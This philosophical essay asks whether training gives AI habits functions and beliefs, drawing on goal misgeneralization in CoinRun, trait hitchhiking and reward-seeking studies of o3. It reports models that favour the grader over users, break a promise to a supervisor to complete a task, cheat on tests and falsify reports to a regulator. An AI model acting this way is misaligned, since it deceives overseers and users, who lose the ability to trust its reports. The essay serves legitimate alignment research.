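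Developers know this and try to make the score reflect more of their purposes. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a set of realistic conversations, in fields such as health, law and engineering, that test whether a model stays honest and open to correction when there is pressure not to be. OpenAI then used some of these conversations in reinforcement learning, so that the score directly rewarded honesty and openness to correction.

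### Does training select anything?

The score matters most to anyone who explains function by a history of selection, as Millikan and Garson do. But training usually adjusts a single model, which has no offspring.

Millikan's account of function requires reproduction, in a broad sense. Roughly, a later thing reproduces an earlier one if it resembles the earlier one because of it, so that if the earlier thing had been different in some respect, the later one would have been different in the same way. A photocopy meets this condition, and so does a model after one training step, since nearly all its parameters are almost exactly what they were before. But the versions of a model don't compete, because each has one successor whether it does well or badly.

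Some training does make copies compete. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a loop that runs many instances of one model, keeps those whose actions earn rewards for the next round, and drops the rest. Something similar can happen after training, when a customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one, or a platform cuts off an instance that breaks a rule. Developers also compare several trained versions and make thousands of copies of the one they release. Millikan's theory can treat these cases much like irons that a foundry keeps casting because customers like them.

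Garson's looser requirement covers more of ordinary training. He requires only that something persist in preference to its rivals because of what it does, like the infant's piercing cry. A common method of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization, fits this description well. The model writes, say, eight answers to an arithmetic problem, and two are right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The procedure then changes the model's parameters to make answers that score above the average more probable and the others less probable.

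Garson had to explain why habits form a population when rocks on a beach don't. There is a good reason to treat a trained system's possible answers to a question as a population. Their probabilities add up to one, so one answer can become more probable only if others become less probable, whereas a hard rock survives without taking anything from a soft one.

Training on existing text fits the idea of selection less well, because the model doesn't try out several answers and keep the best. Instead, gradient descent calculates which way to adjust each parameter. This may matter less than it seems, because Dretske's theory of learning didn't require competing variants. If training strengthened part of the network because of what that part contributed to earlier predictions, then its past effects explain why it is there now and connected as it is. That seems enough to give it a function that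 it can fail to perform, even if "tuned for" describes its history better than "selected for".

### The agent that ran past the coin

It can still be hard to say which effect a trained habit is for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent became good at getting there. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

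They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The agent could still play the game well, but it wasn't playing for the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test with an agent that had trained on 100,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. A character that runs to the right will often bump into a coin on the way. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, so it may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

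During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end always went together, so the agent would have earned the same score whichever it was after. Flies and small dark dots go together in the same way for a frog. Sober's question about causes helps to some extent, because only touching the coin produced the reward. An agent that reached the end of a level with no coin would have scored nothing. If the habit of running right persisted because it led to coins, its function on the selected-effect account is to get coins. When the coin is somewhere else, the habit fails to perform that function.

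But knowing the function doesn't let anyone predict what the agent will do. Someone who assumes that the agent wants the coin and can see where it is will wrongly expect it to stop for the coin. Assuming that the agent wants to reach the end gives correct predictions on both the training and test levels. So the function of the agent's habit differs from what the agent is best described as wanting.

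It may be too generous to say that the agent wants anything. Bennett would ask whether a desire to reach the end unites cases that share no single stimulus or movement. The agent jumps and dodges differently on different levels, but "go right and avoid whatever kills you" describes all of this about as briefly as "it wants to reach the end".

Moving the coin during training changes the agent that training produces, whereas repainting the balls in Sober's sorting toy only revealed what the toy was sorting by. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place, and the more often it was, the more likely the agent was to go after the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) found that placing the coin randomly within the last fifth of each level was enough to train an agent that could cope with coins anywhere.

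### Traits that come along with the reward

Some traits that training produces may have no function. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) warn in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that reinforcement learning can likewise spread traits that the reward doesn't explicitly target.

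They treat a model's possible answers as a population and show that an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, describes how training changes it. Let *s* be how much of some trait an answer has, and let *ω* be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait, *T*, is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

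The covariance measures whether answers with more of the trait became more probable. The other term is an average that accounts for any change in how much of the trait a given answer has. It is zero for any trait we can judge from the text alone, since a flattering answer is just as flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a question, two right and two wrong, and training rewards only correctness. A training step raises the probability of each right answer from 25 to 30 per cent and lowers that of each wrong one to 20 per cent, so *ω* is 1.2 for the right answers and 0.8 for the wrong ones. If only the two right answers flatter the user, the covariance between *ω* and flattery is 0.1, and the probability of a flattering answer rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If one right answer and one wrong answer are flattering, the covariance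 is zero and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model. They trained it on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each question came with a hint, such as a statement that another person had suggested D. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. The hints were nearly always right in some training runs and nearly always wrong in others. The researchers then tested each trained model with wrong hints.

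| How often hints were right in training | Runs in which the model ended up following nearly every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The equation closely fit these changes. A model trained without hints learned the arithmetic and got 99 per cent of the test questions right when given no hint.

By the definition in the paper, following hints is a "hitchhiker", because the reward didn't explicitly target it. But this definition covers two cases that Sober kept apart. In a simulation that the three also ran, a trait tended to occur in good answers but had no effect on the reward, and it spread anyway. That is selection *of* the trait, and the foxes' ears may be another example. Following hints is different. A model that can't yet do the arithmetic will be right about 25 per cent of the time if it guesses, and 75 per cent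 of the time if it follows hints that are right that often. Following the hint caused the higher score, so there was selection *for* it, although nobody wanted it. (When hints are right only 25 per cent of the time, following them is no better than guessing, and no run produced the habit.)

A covariance between a trait and success shows only that the two went together, not whether the trait contributed to the success or was a by-product. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to remove the trait. She may be able to remove a by-product without lowering the score, but a trait that earned the reward is likely to return as long as training still rewards it.

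### Working for the grader

A model might also pursue the reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards exactly that.

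To tell the two apart, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a certain style of programming and users favoured the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party liked and never showed a model acting on it. If each copy writes code in the style the grader favours in its documents, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

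Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, taken from different stages of a training run that left out safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Models that others had trained to cheat on tests also followed the grader more after that training. In one of them, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

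In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. When the documents said the grader rewards completed tasks and the leadership wants honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. When they said the reverse, it did so 9 per cent of the time. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time in the first case and 24 per cent in the second.

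The two copies of the late model had the same history of rewards, so their rewards can't explain why one broke its promise much more often than the other. They differed in their information about the grader, and the information was made up. Like the chess computer's misplaced rook, this case calls for the intentional stance.

An early version of the experiment went wrong in a way that makes talk of beliefs even more natural. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, and gave it documents saying that EU law required a certain style and that the leadership had no stated view. The model adopted the style anyway because, according to its written reasoning, the leadership must endorse EU law. This is hard to describe without mentioning an aim, a piece of information and a conclusion the model drew from it.

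On some tasks, however, the models seldom recalled the documents, and on two of the four main sets of tasks the evidence that o3 became more reward-seeking was mixed. The result may also not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported finding no such effect after trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

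It would be absurd to say that a frog's state means "something that increases fitness", because a frog can't respond to fitness as such. But it isn't absurd to say that a language model aims for whatever its grader rewards, because the model was trained on text about graders and can reason about them. Before breaking its promise, one late version of o3 worked out that an honest report of failure wouldn't pass the grader's tests.

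More varied training helped with the CoinRun agent, but it may not help here. The reward moves with the coin wherever engineers put it, so no new level will expose an agent that is tracking the reward. Variety could even make matters worse. If a model trains on a hundred different games, a habit of running right earns reward in one of them, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards, and doing it, earns reward in all hundred. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of it on several reinforcement learning methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics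 of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very improbable at the start, provided that training is varied enough.

Even a model that scores highly everywhere need not be seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that would do equally well in training. For example, a model that wanted people to go on using it would also have a reason to score highly. We therefore can't tell from the score which motivation a model has, just as we couldn't tell whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

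### Does a language model believe anything?

Some think the word "belief" is used too freely in these debates. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking her friend Bob, and then a chatbot, which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi". Bob knows that Alice asked the question and what she wants to find out, and he could check his answer on a map. The language model at the core of the chatbot only produces likely continuations of text. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", for example, even though those words don't state a fact that anyone could know.

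He allows that a bare language model contains knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does. Dennett made a similar distinction with his example of a sheik whose encyclopaedia did not affect what he did. A bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a chatbot or some other system, so the two philosophers may not disagree much.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that his earlier point was about when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He rejects some readers' interpretation that a chatbot is *just* a predictor of words and therefore can't have beliefs. He thinks the word applies most naturally to creatures that find something out and then change what they say and do. If we ask a simple chatbot whether the pot over there is full of water, it can't go and look. As a system gains cameras, the ability to run programs and perhaps a body, the word needs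 fewer caveats.

By this standard, the case for caution is weaker than it was in 2022. AI systems now routinely write a program, run it, read the error message and correct the faulty line. Such a system has found something out and acted on it, although it still has no access to the pot unless someone gives it a camera or a robot. People also believe many things they have only read about, and for most of us the location of Burundi is one of them.

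A more sweeping argument, that a model trained only to predict words has internal states that are only about words, confuses function with content. At most, the training task shows that the states are *for* predicting words. Dretske's jay learned to avoid monarch butterflies because one made it ill, but the state that makes it turn away is about butterflies, not its own stomach. Similarly, a model that reads written records of chess games might predict the next move better if one of its states tracked the rook's position. That state would be for predicting words, but it would be about a rook. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives a different reply, that the word representations this training produces also work very well in many other tasks involving meaning, such as translation.

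To find out what a state is about, researchers have to learn what changes it and what effects it has. Anthropic has done this to some extent with its model Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that the model's internal states differ between environments that are easier to cheat in and those that are harder. When researchers weakened its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and received less reward. This is better evidence than a fluent answer because it connects a particular state to both the model's surroundings and its behavior.

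Researchers disagree about whether to describe such findings in terms of beliefs and desires. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that they should, with a running log of what an AI system believes and wants as one goal. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), Betley thinks the current language for describing these models is probably holding back research, and that better language would correspond more closely to what happens in training. A cognitive pattern is a computation that certain contexts can activate and that influences the system's actions. A cleaning robot might have one that makes it grab trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view.

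Cognitive patterns belong to the design stance. A pattern has triggers and effects, and training may have given it a function, but we can describe it without saying that it is about anything. This kind of description suits the CoinRun agent, which may have nothing more than a few such patterns. It works less well for the model that reasoned about EU law, because saying only that some computation influenced the model's code leaves out that the model had drawn a conclusion, and that the conclusion could be wrong. We can use different vocabularies for different systems, or for the same system on different occasions, as Dennett's chess player could.

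### Words that already have functions

A model's words might mean something even if the model has no beliefs. Grindrod doubts that language models are sources of mental intentionality, but argues that they use words meaningfully because the words belong to a language that already existed. Suppose an ant on a beach happens to trace the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned". The ant hasn't used the sentence, and its track could have had the same shape if nobody had ever spoken English. But a language model's sentences depend on an enormous number of sentences that people wrote.

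Grindrod applies Millikan's theory, among others. It holds that words have functions for much the same reason that hearts do. People keep copying the word "rain" from one another because earlier uses of it helped speakers tell hearers about rain. Each new use is a copy of earlier ones and has the same function, even when the speaker is lying. A model's "rain" is a copy too, so it can have that function whether or not anything in the model amounts to a thought about the weather.

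A model's choice of words depends on everything that came before, and training has kept the choices that fit how people use those words. This distinguishes it from a parrot, whose words are also copies but which says the same phrase whatever anyone wants to know. The other theory Grindrod applies, Gareth Evans's account of names, gives a more limited result. On this account, people who know the person or place a name belongs to keep the name in use, and others use it by relying on them. So a model can use the name "Elba" as most of us do, but it can't be one of the people who know the island.

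If Grindrod is right, a chatbot that tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda has told her something true. This doesn't settle whether the chatbot believes it, since a sentence in a phrasebook can also be true. To find out, we would have to see whether the information affects anything else the system does, such as whether it looks for a border crossing into Burundi when Alice asks it to book a journey south from Rwanda by road.

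### Dennett on counterfeit people

Near the end of his life, Dennett worried about chatbots that could pass for people. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he had argued that the real danger was that we would overestimate how much our tools understand and give them authority too soon, not that machines would become cleverer than us and take over. He wanted AI systems to be tools rather than colleagues. In "The Problem With Counterfeit People", a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, he called for severe penalties for people who create programs that pass as human. He thought even experts found it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance toward anything that talked sensibly to them.

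Dennett could say, without contradicting his earlier view, that a chatbot has something like beliefs and that its users still make a mistake if they take it for a friend. In 1971 he was content to call a chess computer an intentional system if that helped to predict its moves, and the intentional stance often helps to predict a chatbot. But he never said that every intentional system is a person. The chess computer had goals and information, yet nobody would have trusted it with a secret or held it to a promise, whereas people are tempted to do both with a chatbot.

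Dennett's use of "counterfeit" is surprising. A perfect copy of a banknote is counterfeit only because of where it came from, and he had little patience with people who thought that Swampman's origin could deprive him of thoughts. Dennett would presumably have replied that existing chatbots are far from perfect copies of people. In that case his complaint is about what they can't do, and it may weaken as they improve. His point about deception would remain, because people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a human being, however capable the machine is.

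### Whose aims are they?

If the CoinRun agent aims to reach the end of the level, nobody gave it that aim. Its developers wanted it to collect coins and rewarded it only for that. Even this simple program is therefore hard to reconcile with the old view that a machine's goals always come from its makers. Ordinary training can produce a small departure from the makers' goals in an afternoon, far less time than the four centuries the sleeper's robot had.

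An aim may belong only to the system itself and still be very simple, since the robot makes its own plans while the agent only keeps moving to the right. The late version of o3 is somewhere in between. It could connect what it had read about graders with an unfamiliar task and act against what it knew its developers wanted. But Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as something a model does on a certain range of tasks, not as a fixed trait. A model might reason about graders when it writes code, but go by what seems to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation.

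People are inconsistent too, but a person who wants money usually wants it at home as well as at work, and will try unfamiliar ways of getting it. Bennett's unity condition suggests how to check whether the same is true of a model. Researchers can change one piece of the model's information and count how many kinds of behaviour change to match. In o3, a belief about the grader affected which quotation marks it used, whether it kept promises and, in a further test, whether it falsified reports to a regulator.
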